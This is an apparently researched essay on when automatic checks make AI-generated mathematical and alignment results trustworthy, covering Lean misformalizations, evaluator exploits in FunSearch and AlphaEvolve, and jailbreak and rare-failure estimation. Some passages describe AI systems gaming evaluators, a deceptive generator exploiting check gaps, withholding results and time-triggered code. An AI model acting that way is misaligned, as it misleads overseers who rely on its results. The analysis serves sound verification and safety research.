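A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version is true. Schoenfeld's bound, for example, no longer depends on that assumption, and he could drop the condition without following any of Claude's argument. But some benefits do depend on understanding the proof. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hoped that a proof that was both correct and understood would be something like a Rosetta Stone, completing a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

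Another reply is that understanding can come later. Alpöge intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. A general explanation of FunSearch's 512-point cap set came three years after the discovery, and knowing for certain that the set existed gave people a reason to look for one. This proof is much larger, and nobody can promise that its 17 million lines contain an idea short enough to explain.

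Mathematicians have usually understood a proof before having a computer check it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked Lean users to check a proof of his because too few people knew the field well enough to referee it. They confirmed it after half a year, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Alpöge is already certain that the Riemann proof is correct but wants an explanation of it.

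Alignment research would sometimes need only certainty that a statement is true. Suppose an AI system produced an enormous proof that a certain program can never send data out of its sandbox. Engineers could rely on the program without reading the proof, as long as they understood the statement being proved and that statement described the program they were running.

Most questions in alignment research also need an explanation of why a result holds. A theorem about the zeta function never goes out of date, because the function doesn't change. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and a guarantee about one model may not apply to its successor. To find out whether it does, or how to restore it if it doesn't, researchers have to know why it held, which they can't learn from a proof checker's verdict.

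## What if the formal statement does not say what people meant?

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the claim they intended. A statement that doesn't match is called a misformalization. AlphaEvolve's search exploited loose evaluators, and a prover can exploit a loose statement in the same way.

### An odd perfect number

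A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Every perfect number found so far is even, and mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd one exists. If you count n among its own divisors, the divisors of a perfect number n add up to 2n. So it seems reasonable to ask for an odd n whose divisors' total, minus 2n, is zero. Here is that claim in Lean, with a proof:

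```
theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) - 2 * n = 0 :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp⟩
```

The first line states that such an n exists among the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the second line gives n = 1. Lean accepts this. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. The only divisor of 1 is 1, and 1 − 2 is also 0. Any other odd number below 945 would also work.

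The proof is valid but has no bearing on whether an odd perfect number exists. You can repair the statement by writing that the total equals 2n, with no subtraction.

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so division by zero gives zero, and an infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge counts as 0. The second convention caused trouble for the system in *LeanMarathon*, whose formal version of Erdős problem 1196 puts an upper bound on an infinite sum. A divergent sum counted as 0 and so satisfied the bound, until the system added the condition that the sum converges. A mathematician reading the original problem would have assumed convergence without noticing.

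### Error rates in a reviewed library

AlphaProof Nexus's 353 Erdős problems came from Formal Conjectures, a library of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations.

| What went wrong | Misformalizations fixed |
|---|---|
| The Lean version left out a condition, or misplaced a "for every" or "there is" | 140 |
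| Lean's numbers or operations behaved differently from what the writer expected | 103 |
| The source relied on a convention that it didn't state | 23 |
| Someone had copied the problem wrongly before it reached the library | 15 |
| Lean read the symbols differently, for example because of misplaced brackets | 9 |
| The original problem was itself mathematically wrong | 1 |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87 per cent), the source was clear and the translation was wrong. One faulty definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient at every position, which no polynomial can satisfy, because all the coefficients beyond its highest power are zero, and zero is even.

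The Lean version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green was false because it omitted a condition that Green had left unstated. The problem takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a number from each set must be composite. Green was asking about large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This counterexample refutes the Lean version but doesn't answer Green's question.

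The 291 cases include only the errors that somebody noticed. For a better estimate of the error rate, the library's maintainers audited all 100 statements in a frozen test set of solved problems and simpler supporting facts. They found 14 unfaithful statements and treat 14 per cent as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim, so a system could get credit for proving less than intended.

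People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library, and they had missed these errors. The error rate could well be higher for open problems, because nobody has a proof to test the statement against.

### Erdős problem 124

Some misformalizations begin in the original question. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to prove Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard wrote in a Lean community thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that someone who knew the problem first needed to confirm the statement.

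The version that Aristotle proved concerns sums of powers. It starts with a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, each with a list of its powers starting with the number 1. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from the lists, with each entry used at most once.

An old result called Brown's criterion answers it. In increasing order, the entries for these bases are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If the first entry is 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the total of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of some of the entries. Here the entries before 27 add up to 42, so 27 passes. To see that every entry x passes, note that the powers of each base d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition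 on the fractions, all the entries smaller than x then add up to at least x − 1.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. Erdős left the hypothesis out of two of the three papers in which he stated the problem. Alexeev believed that his Lean statement was faithful to the text on the Erdős problems website, or slightly stronger. This is compatible with Tao's account, because Aristotle answered the question on the website, which was easier than the one Erdős probably had in mind.

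The library's own Lean version at first had a different fault, an unintended extra assumption. It did no harm because Aristotle's proof never used it.

The text of problem 728 was so vague that people weren't sure what Erdős had intended. Kevin Barreto announced an Aristotle proof on 4 January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a new formal proof followed two days later, and people regarded the problem as fully resolved only after that.

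Formalization can also improve the original statement. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. After several attempts to write this in Lean, the website added conditions to its version, such as that k is not a power of two.

### Flawed statements are easier to settle

A small share of flawed statements in a library can produce a large share of the apparent discoveries. Suppose 30 of a library's 1,000 open problems contain a slip that makes them easy. A system that can settle 80 per cent of the flawed statements and 1 per cent of the sound ones will settle 24 flawed statements and about 10 sound ones, and the kernel will accept all of the proofs.

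AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations, where the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. The maintainers therefore check the statement by hand whenever a system settles an open conjecture.

Moalla and colleagues ran their prover, h1, on 236 statements that the library listed as open, and it settled eight. Two of these came from Written on the Wall II, a list of conjectures about networks, and h1 proved them only after the team had corrected the Lean statements. Conjecture 100 uses the number of connections each point has in the complement of a network, which joins exactly the pairs of points that the original leaves unjoined, but the Lean version used the original network's connections. The Lean version of Conjecture 314 used the wrong measure of the longest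 path of a certain kind. The team lists at least ten defective statements in all.

The nine Erdős results from AlphaProof Nexus show how much can depend on interpretation even when a statement is sound. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed the seven numbered problems behind these results. They count four as unambiguously resolved. Nexus settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and for problem 138 it proved only a variant that Erdős had also posed, so both remain open.

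The answer to the first part of Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper density, which follows its high points, and a lower density, which follows its low ones. Nexus disproved the version with an exact density and proved the version with upper density. The lower-density version is still open, although the website now marks the problem as solved.

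### Long chains of definitions

To understand a formal statement, you have to understand the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. The kernel checks that each definition is well formed but can't check that it has the intended meaning. If each definition had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a statement that used three of them would have a 3 per cent chance of containing an error, and one that used 20 would have an 18 per cent chance.

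Mathlib's established definitions are probably safer than that, so most of the risk lies in definitions written for a particular problem. For instance, h1 found a short disproof of the library's version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, one of the best-known open problems in geometry. The theorem statement looked correct, but it relied on the library's own definition of the spaces the conjecture covers, which lacked a standard condition. Without that condition, the statement also covered spaces in which some pairs of points can't be separated, such as a line with two origins.

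Conjectures about integer sequences carry much less of this risk because, as Adamczewski (2026) explains in *OEIS Open*, they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations on them. Reviewers found no misformalization among the sequence conjectures that Nexus proved, which fits this explanation. Some risk remains, though. Adamczewski ran other models on all the sequence conjectures that Nexus had tried, then rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's accepted solutions with Comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures because of an unusual defect in their Lean statements.

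### What each remedy catches

The easiest remedy is to have a prover try both to prove and to disprove the statement. Trying to disprove the formal version of Green's problem would have exposed the flaw at N = 1, and trying to prove the odd perfect number statement would have exposed its flaw. A suspiciously short proof or disproof is a reason to reread the statement. But this method finds only flaws that make a statement easy to settle, so it would probably have missed the seven statements in the audit whose meaning had shifted but which were still hard.

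The writer of a definition can check it before anyone uses it by proving test lemmas, which are simple facts that should follow from it. One example is that x + 1 counts as a polynomial with odd coefficients, which would have been impossible to prove from the faulty definition. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 tests of this kind and 608 basic facts about new definitions, together more than a third of the library. These help catch faulty definitions, but someone can still use a correct definition in the wrong theorem.

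Two people can also formalize the same problem separately and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one writes that the sum of the divisors equals 2n and the other writes that the sum minus 2n is zero, the proof will fail at n = 1. Andrew Sutherland used a related method on the Riemann hypothesis, checking that the formal version implied known equivalent statements. However, two independent versions of problem 124 would have agreed if both writers had worked from the text that omitted the condition.

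Expert review is the only one of these methods that can find an error in the source, and it works best when the expert knows the problem's history. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark includes 18 machine-formalized statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Where a problem had several possible readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which no program could have done for him. But reviewers read charitably, so they tend to miss the same unstated conventions that the writer missed.

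Definitions become more trustworthy with long public use. If Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, some of the many theorems that use it would have been impossible to prove, and somebody would have noticed. It also helps if the statement exists before any proof does, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Formal Conjectures likewise contained a Lean version of the Jacobian conjecture before Claude found the counterexample. A new definition has no such record, which is one reason formal statements about AI safety are hard to trust.

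### When a model writes the statement too

People wrote the first statements in Formal Conjectures by hand. Most recent contributors use AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare the Lean version with its source. Machine translators make mistakes, and AlphaProof's mistranslated many of its training problems.

A model that writes both the statement and the proof can misread the problem the same way in both. A system that gets credit for accepted proofs also does better if the statement is easy, even if it isn't trying to cheat. When Aristotle completed a Lean proof for Erdős problem 367, Alexeev formalized the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This took little work compared with reading the proof, since the statement is usually much shorter.

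*LeanMarathon* divides the work instead. People supply the target theorems, and one AI agent turns them into Lean statements. A second agent, which can't edit anything, compares the statements with the targets before any proving begins. Before writing proofs, the proving agents look for errors in the statements assigned to them and test easy or extreme cases. They can report a faulty statement but can't change it.

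These checks found mistakes in the intermediate steps. In one case an agent reduced a lemma's conclusion to 1 ≤ 0, and in another to 4/3 ≤ 2/3. But every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.5, so the same misunderstanding of a piece of mathematics could affect both the writer and the reviewer.

### A correct formal proof and a faulty written one

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written proof that people read. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) found such a mismatch when they solved Erdős problem 650 in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*. The problem starts with m whole numbers and an interval twice as long as the largest of them. The goal is to match as many of the numbers as possible with multiples of themselves inside the interval, using each multiple only once. They proved that with 100 numbers, you can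 always match at least 20, and sometimes no more than 20.

The main idea is to give each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half of the interval, so that no two numbers get the same pair. If the numbers together have L multiples in the left half and R in the right, there are L × R possible pairs. With 100 numbers, L × R must be at least 100, so L + R must be at least 20. The rest of the proof follows from a standard theorem about matchings.

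ChatGPT drafted this argument, but in one special case its rule for choosing pairs sometimes gave two numbers the same pair. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 30, and the numbers include 5, 10 and 15. The special case sets aside the midpoint, 15. A natural choice for 5 is the pair of numbers 5 away from the midpoint, 10 and 20, but that pair is also needed for 10.

The three mathematicians gave the draft to Aristotle, which returned a complete Lean proof. They noticed only afterwards that the rule in the draft was wrong, which worried and confused them because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that works. In the example, the new rule goes two steps to each side and gives 5 the pair 5 and 25.

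Until they noticed the error, they had a correct formal proof and an incorrect written proof of the same theorem. Anyone who trusted the draft because Lean had "checked it" would have accepted a faulty argument for a true theorem, and could have reached a false result by applying the faulty rule to another problem. The same caution applies to the OpenAI manuscripts that came with Lean versions, since a Lean proof supports the accompanying text only as far as somebody has compared the two.

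*LeanMarathon* automates part of this comparison. It keeps a written explanation beside each Lean lemma and rejects a change if the explanation cites different lemmas than the Lean proof uses. This check catches a proof that takes a different route, but it would probably miss a new rule inside a single step, as in problem 650.

Another option is to write the text from the formal proof, as happened with problem 728. Van Doorn and colleagues also resolved their own mismatch this way, rewriting the argument by hand around Aristotle's rule. The proofs in their paper are about half as long as the originals.

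## Which conditions made automatic checking sufficient?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch suits problems with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program skeleton with a single open part. Those features make a search likely to succeed, but they aren't enough to justify believing what it finds, because a search can also score well by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. People could believe in the 512-point cap set for seven reasons, and cases in which one was missing show why each matters.

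### A fixed goal and an affordable check

Mathematicians had defined cap sets long before FunSearch existed, so nobody could adjust the definition to fit the 512-point set it found. If people choose the criterion for success only after seeing the candidates, they can pick one that the best candidate already meets, and passing that check confirms very little.

Research goals are often less settled than this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. They worked out much of what they wanted by running the system, looking at the results and changing the setup. This is harmless if they change only the score that guides the search and keep the test for their final claim fixed. For example, a mathematician might try a dozen ways of scoring arrangements of spheres, but the final arrangement still has to have no overlapping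 spheres.

The check also has to be fast enough to run on every candidate. In the cap set runs, each program could run for at most 30 seconds, so a million programs needed at most 30 million seconds of processor time. The FunSearch team typically used 150 evaluators at once, so the checking would take at most a little over two days. If a person needed an hour to check each program, a million programs would take 500 years of full-time work.

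For this reason, Google DeepMind says that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of AlphaEvolve's scope. When each check takes more time or resources, the generator has to be right more often. A chemist who needs a week in the laboratory to test one candidate can test about 50 a year. A generator that is right once in a million attempts is useless to her, but one that is right once in 20 would give her two or three successes a year. FunSearch could use a mediocre generator only because its evaluator took so little computation to run.

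### A million candidates

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000. It will rarely mislead someone checking a single answer, but a search that tests a million bad candidates will accept about 100 of them. If the search also finds four correct ones, 96 per cent of the accepted results are wrong. For the search to have only a 1 per cent chance of accepting any bad candidate, the evaluator could wrongly accept no more than one in 100 million.

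This calculation assumes that candidates exploit flaws in the evaluator only by chance. The search makes false high scores more common than that, because it builds on whatever scores well. Once a program exploits a flaw, its false high score makes it a likely starting point for later programs, which will tend to exploit the same flaw.

Exact checks can make false acceptance extremely rare with almost no computation. When Wang and colleagues ask a model for an exact formula for a constant, the prompt shows at most five significant figures, while the checking program compares up to 20 digits. If a model proposed a million formulas with values spread evenly between 1 and 10, about 11 would match the five-figure value by luck, because there are 90,000 five-figure numbers in that range. Each extra digit makes a lucky match ten times less likely, so the chance that any of the formulas would match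 to 20 figures is about one in 90 trillion.

Bérczi had to make one of his checks exact during a project. The task was to find a program that rebuilds an unknown network from all the networks that result from deleting one of its points. The evaluator therefore had to decide whether two networks were the same apart from the numbering of their points. At first it compared fingerprints, which a fast method computes from each point's neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. But different networks can have the same fingerprint. For example, this kind of method can't tell a ring of six points from two separate triangles, because every point in both has exactly two neighbours. Bérczi saw a risk that AlphaEvolve would learn which networks the evaluator confuses without learning to rebuild them, so he switched to an exact comparison, at least for the smaller networks.

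Noise produces false winners even when the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. Suppose researchers compare 150 equally good methods, each with a true score of 50, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will score about 55. If the researchers measure it again, they should expect a score of about 50.

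The same noise can hide a real improvement. If one of the 150 methods were 3 points better than the rest, it would rank first only about one time in seven. Measuring every method 16 times and averaging the results would cut the noise to half a point and the margin the winner gains by luck to about 1.3 points, but it would take 16 times as much testing.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes AlphaEvolve users whose search scores crept up by chance without any real progress. The usual remedy is to test the best candidate on data that the search never used, as the FunSearch team did with its bin-packing rules and Google did with its scheduler. But if that candidate does badly and the researchers go back for another, they have started using the new data to select candidates too.

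### Keeping the check separate

AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but the evaluator still has to handle whatever a candidate program returns, and some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Suppose a Python evaluator counts points by checking the length of the returned list. A program could return a custom object that reports a length of one million but contains no points. The evaluator can avoid this by copying the points into its own list and counting those.

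A check can also depend on the generator by sharing its mistakes. Suppose a model misreads a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts. If an independent reviewer overlooks a tenth of these misreadings, 1 per cent of the attempts will be wrong and get through. A second copy of the model may misread the problem in the same way and let all 10 per cent through. Part of Wang and colleagues' check has this weakness. Their comparison of 20 digits is exact, but a language model judges whether an answer breaks their rules against hiding a numerical calculation or a hard-coded constant.

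For cap sets, the score was the size of the set, which is what mathematicians wanted to increase. When the score is only a proxy, a candidate can score well and still be worthless. Another of Bérczi's problems concerns Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and each column. Each square has a sign, plus or minus, and he wanted a rule that pairs squares of opposite sign. One requirement was that applying the rule twice should give back the original square. A rule that leaves every square unchanged fully meets this requirement but pairs nothing, so he also measured how often the rule reversed the sign and how often it changed the square at all.

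The cap set could also be accepted without accepting any other result from FunSearch. The search built new programs from earlier ones over many generations, but the evaluator tested each finished set from scratch, so an earlier program's mistake couldn't make the final set invalid.

Research becomes less secure as it builds on more uncertain results. If 20 findings each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, and a conclusion needs all of them, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all of them are right. Lean proofs can be extremely long because their steps are much more reliable. But suppose a proof has 100,000 modules, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of containing an error that Lean missed. There would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error.

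Finally, a failed attempt used up only computing time. FunSearch fell short of 512 points in 136 of its 140 runs, and this harmed nobody. Google tested candidate scheduling rules in a simulator because the bad ones would have wasted capacity in its live data centres throughout the search. The candidates are also untested code, which could do damage simply by running, so FunSearch ran them in a sandbox.

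### Why the generator's motives don't affect the truth

A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whether the generator was guessing, trying to help or trying to deceive. Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaProof's final Lean check gives "absolute assurance of correctness", assuming that the kernel and the axioms are sound.

A generator's motives start to matter when the check has gaps. Suppose 1 per cent of a generator's candidates are right, and the check accepts all of these and one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, about 99 per cent of the accepted candidates are right. But a generator that is trying to deceive and knows where the gap is can submit only wrong candidates that the check will accept. Then none of the accepted candidates are right, although the check hasn't changed. So the reliability of an imperfect check also depends on where the candidates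 come from, and no single figure describes it.

Even a sound check covers only the claim it tests. A cap set is a fixed list of points, so it cannot change after it is checked. But an accepted program keeps running, and a hostile generator could write one that passes every test and behaves differently after a certain date. Google's scheduling rule leaves little room for this because it is a formula with four terms, which an engineer can read.

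### What a sound check does not reveal

An automatic check gives no information about results the generator withheld. If a generator could find 512-point sets in every run but submitted them in only four of 140 runs, its record would look the same as FunSearch's. Nobody has reason to suspect this of the model FunSearch used, but its scores could not have ruled it out. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that researchers could one day label some inequalities "AlphaEvolve-hard" because the system fails on them. That label would be informative only if the system had tried its best. Running a different system on the same problem would help, unless both held back.

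A selection of true results can also mislead. Suppose a company asks an AI system to look for weaknesses in two encryption methods, and the system submits three working attacks on the first and none on the second. If it also found an attack on the second and withheld it, the company may wrongly choose the second method.

People can check answers only to questions that somebody asks. AI agents with web search drew up the first list of problems for Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and human experts then narrowed it down. The experts could reject unsuitable problems but were less likely to notice ones the agents had left out.

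Automatic checking also doesn't measure a result's importance. Lean accepts a two-line proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hubert and colleagues say that giving AI a sense of mathematical taste or interestingness remains an open research question. Wang and colleagues rate their problems by difficulty, but say the ratings come from their own expertise and are not objective.

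Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an established open problem clearly shows that a discovery is new and didn't come from the model's training data. The argument is convincing for the cap set problem, where many people had tried to beat the record of 496 points. But it depends on people knowing the record correctly, which no evaluator can check.

### Five results compared

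The table shows how the seven conditions apply to five of the results. For the last two results, the claim is that the rule will work well in practice.

| Condition | 512-point cap set | 48-multiplication method | Lean proof | FunSearch's bin-packing rules | Google's data-centre scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stated the goal before the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The check was cheap compared with the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation |
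| False acceptance was close to impossible | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the strictest checks | No | No |
| The check did not depend on the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The check tested the thing people wanted | Yes | Yes | Only if the formal statement is right | No, only sample problems | Partly, through past workloads |
| The result stood alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it relied on a simulator |
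| Failure cost only computing time | Yes | Yes | Yes | In testing, but not in use | In testing, but not in use |

The conditions apply to each claim separately, even when the claims are about the same rule. The claim that FunSearch's bin-packing rule gets a certain score on a particular dataset meets all the conditions, but the claim that the rule will save bins in a warehouse does not.

The scheduler fully meets fewer of the conditions than the bin-packing rules do, but there is better evidence that it works in use. Google kept measuring it after deployment, and according to DeepMind's account in AIwire (2025), by May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year with consistent savings. For a company trying to use its computers better, these measurements are more useful than a proof about a simplified model of a data centre. But they took a year and covered only one rule, which had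 already passed the search and Google's other tests. Google could not have measured every candidate this way.

### Good checks without partial credit

The search can fail even on a problem that meets all seven conditions. For example, Frank Nelson Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are easy to check, but an evolutionary search would have nothing to build on, because checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it is. A number that differs from the true factor by 1 fails just as one that differs by a million does. Trying every prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller factor, which is easy for a computer, but this method quickly becomes hopeless for larger numbers.

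Some of Wang and colleagues' problems have the same difficulty. One type requires finding a Hadamard matrix of a size for which none is known. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a candidate almost instantly, but the benchmark scores it only as a pass or a fail. Most of the leading models score below 10 per cent on the benchmark, although every problem in it has an automatic check. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when it can improve a smooth score step by step and sometimes struggles otherwise.

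Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope in 2023 because they saw no clear way to give a half-finished proof a score that could guide a search. They contrasted theorem proving with MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many as possible of a list of logical conditions. A candidate that satisfies 91 of 100 conditions is better than one that satisfies 90, so the count can guide the search.

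AlphaProof got round this with a learned estimate of how many steps remained. But it trained only on successful attempts, so it learned nothing directly from problems it never solved. Even training on easier variants did not enable it to solve the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad, although Lean would have checked proofs of them as readily as it checked proofs of the three problems AlphaProof did solve.

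On the network problem, few early programs could rebuild a network exactly, so an exact test alone gave the search almost no guidance. Bérczi added partial credit by hand for getting the right total number of connections and the right number at each point. Different networks can match in both respects, as the ring of six points and the two triangles do, so the search could have found programs that earned this credit without solving the problem. He therefore weighted the exact comparison so heavily that no gain in partial credit could make up for a worse match. After about two days, AlphaEvolve had a program that rebuilt all 1,420 test networks of one type. It is still a conjecture that the program works on every network of that type.

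## Which quantities in alignment research can a program score?

Programs can already score many things in alignment research, such as how often a model helps with a harmful request, how many hidden flaws an auditor finds, and how well a detector separates bad answers from good ones. Most of these scores easily meet some of the seven conditions. People can fix the goal in advance, and a failed attempt uses only computing time as long as the model stays in a sandbox. It is much harder to make false acceptances rare and to measure what people want to know.

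### A jailbreak is a certificate

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. One working prompt is enough to prove that someone can get a model to write a scam email, and anyone with access to the model can check this by sending the prompt and reading the reply.

Failing to find a prompt that works does little to prove that no prompt will, because that claim covers every possible prompt. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, experts attacked a prototype set of classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for harmful content, for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This shows that the classifiers are hard to beat with the methods those experts tried, but someone with a better idea might beat them quickly.

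A search that finds no failures can put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate only if the tests are random draws from the situation people care about. Suppose you ask a model the same question 10,000 times and never get a harmful answer. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. If people ask the question a million times a day, that would be 300 harmful answers a day. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, since they choose their wording to make the model fail.

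Testing each question once misses a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five freely available models with safety training. They first took one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers per question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
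|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 63 per cent of questions when each is asked 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation. A person can check any flagged answer by reading it, which is a practical advantage of evidence made up of examples.

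### How often a rare failure happens

A program can measure how often a behaviour occurs by sampling many answers and counting those that show it. This takes a huge amount of computing when the behaviour is rare, so researchers look for shortcuts and check them against direct sampling where that is still practical.

Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20 per cent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 per cent of the time, each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful answer. In 500 samples the answer appears about 100 times, which adds up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the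 correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the answer.

These estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But an estimate can be far too low if the original model has a way of misbehaving that the unsafe version rarely shows. Brute force can't detect this error for the rarest failures. One of the estimates is 5 in a trillion, so you would need about 200 billion answers to expect to see that failure once. The comparison left out questions on which brute force found nothing. If brute force finds ten harmful answers in 10,000, the true rate could still be from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

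Even a large reference sample may contain few failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a different shortcut on a model writing stories that a classifier may flag as toxic. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from 13 flagged stories in 1,048,576 samples. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Comparing a method with this reference would reveal an error of a factor of ten, but would not reliably reveal an error of 50%.

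With very small models, researchers can find the true rates of much rarer events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to estimate how often a random input makes a particular word the top prediction of a model with one, two or four layers. Earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Two existing methods, which search for inputs that trigger the word, often found none for the rarest words and estimated a rate of zero.

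Two other methods avoided this, and which of them scored better depended on how the score penalized errors. One systematically overestimated the rates, while Parulekar and Liu's method was closer on average but had errors that varied more from word to word. On a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on two of the three networks and tied on the other. Another standard score is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. It gives a penalty of 1.4 to an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 to one ten times too low, and on it the overestimating method did better. A company checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but knowing the true rates doesn't determine which score to use.

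The rate for one question is also a poor guide to the rates for similar questions. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 per cent when a rewording asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently". Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings favours estimates that are too high by luck, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers quickly.

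People care most about questions that nobody has tested yet. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst rates in the rest. However, they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" question would have closely resembled one in the first group. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted whether the worst question in a larger set would get dangerous instructions from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku more than half the time, and was right in 75 per cent of cases. That test counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a keyword specific to the substance, which is easy to compute but fairly crude.

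### Oversight on questions with an answer key

Oversight methods are meant to help a weaker judge, such as a person or a small model, supervise a stronger model. For example, a second AI might criticize the stronger model's answers before the judge decides. Researchers can test such a method on questions with known answers by hiding the answer key from the judge and counting how often the judge's verdicts match it. On multiple-choice questions, a program can do this exactly with almost no computing. "Performance gap recovered", the score that Anthropic's automated researchers had to raise, also depends on an answer key.

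A judge's average accuracy can improve even when oversight fails completely. Suppose a judge working alone gets 60 per cent of the questions right, and an AI adviser gets 75 per cent right. A judge who always agrees with the adviser will also score 75 per cent, so the oversight method appears to add 15 points. But the judge is wrong on every question the adviser gets wrong, and those are the questions oversight is meant to catch. Researchers can expose this failure by separately reporting the judge's accuracy on those questions, which would be zero in this case.

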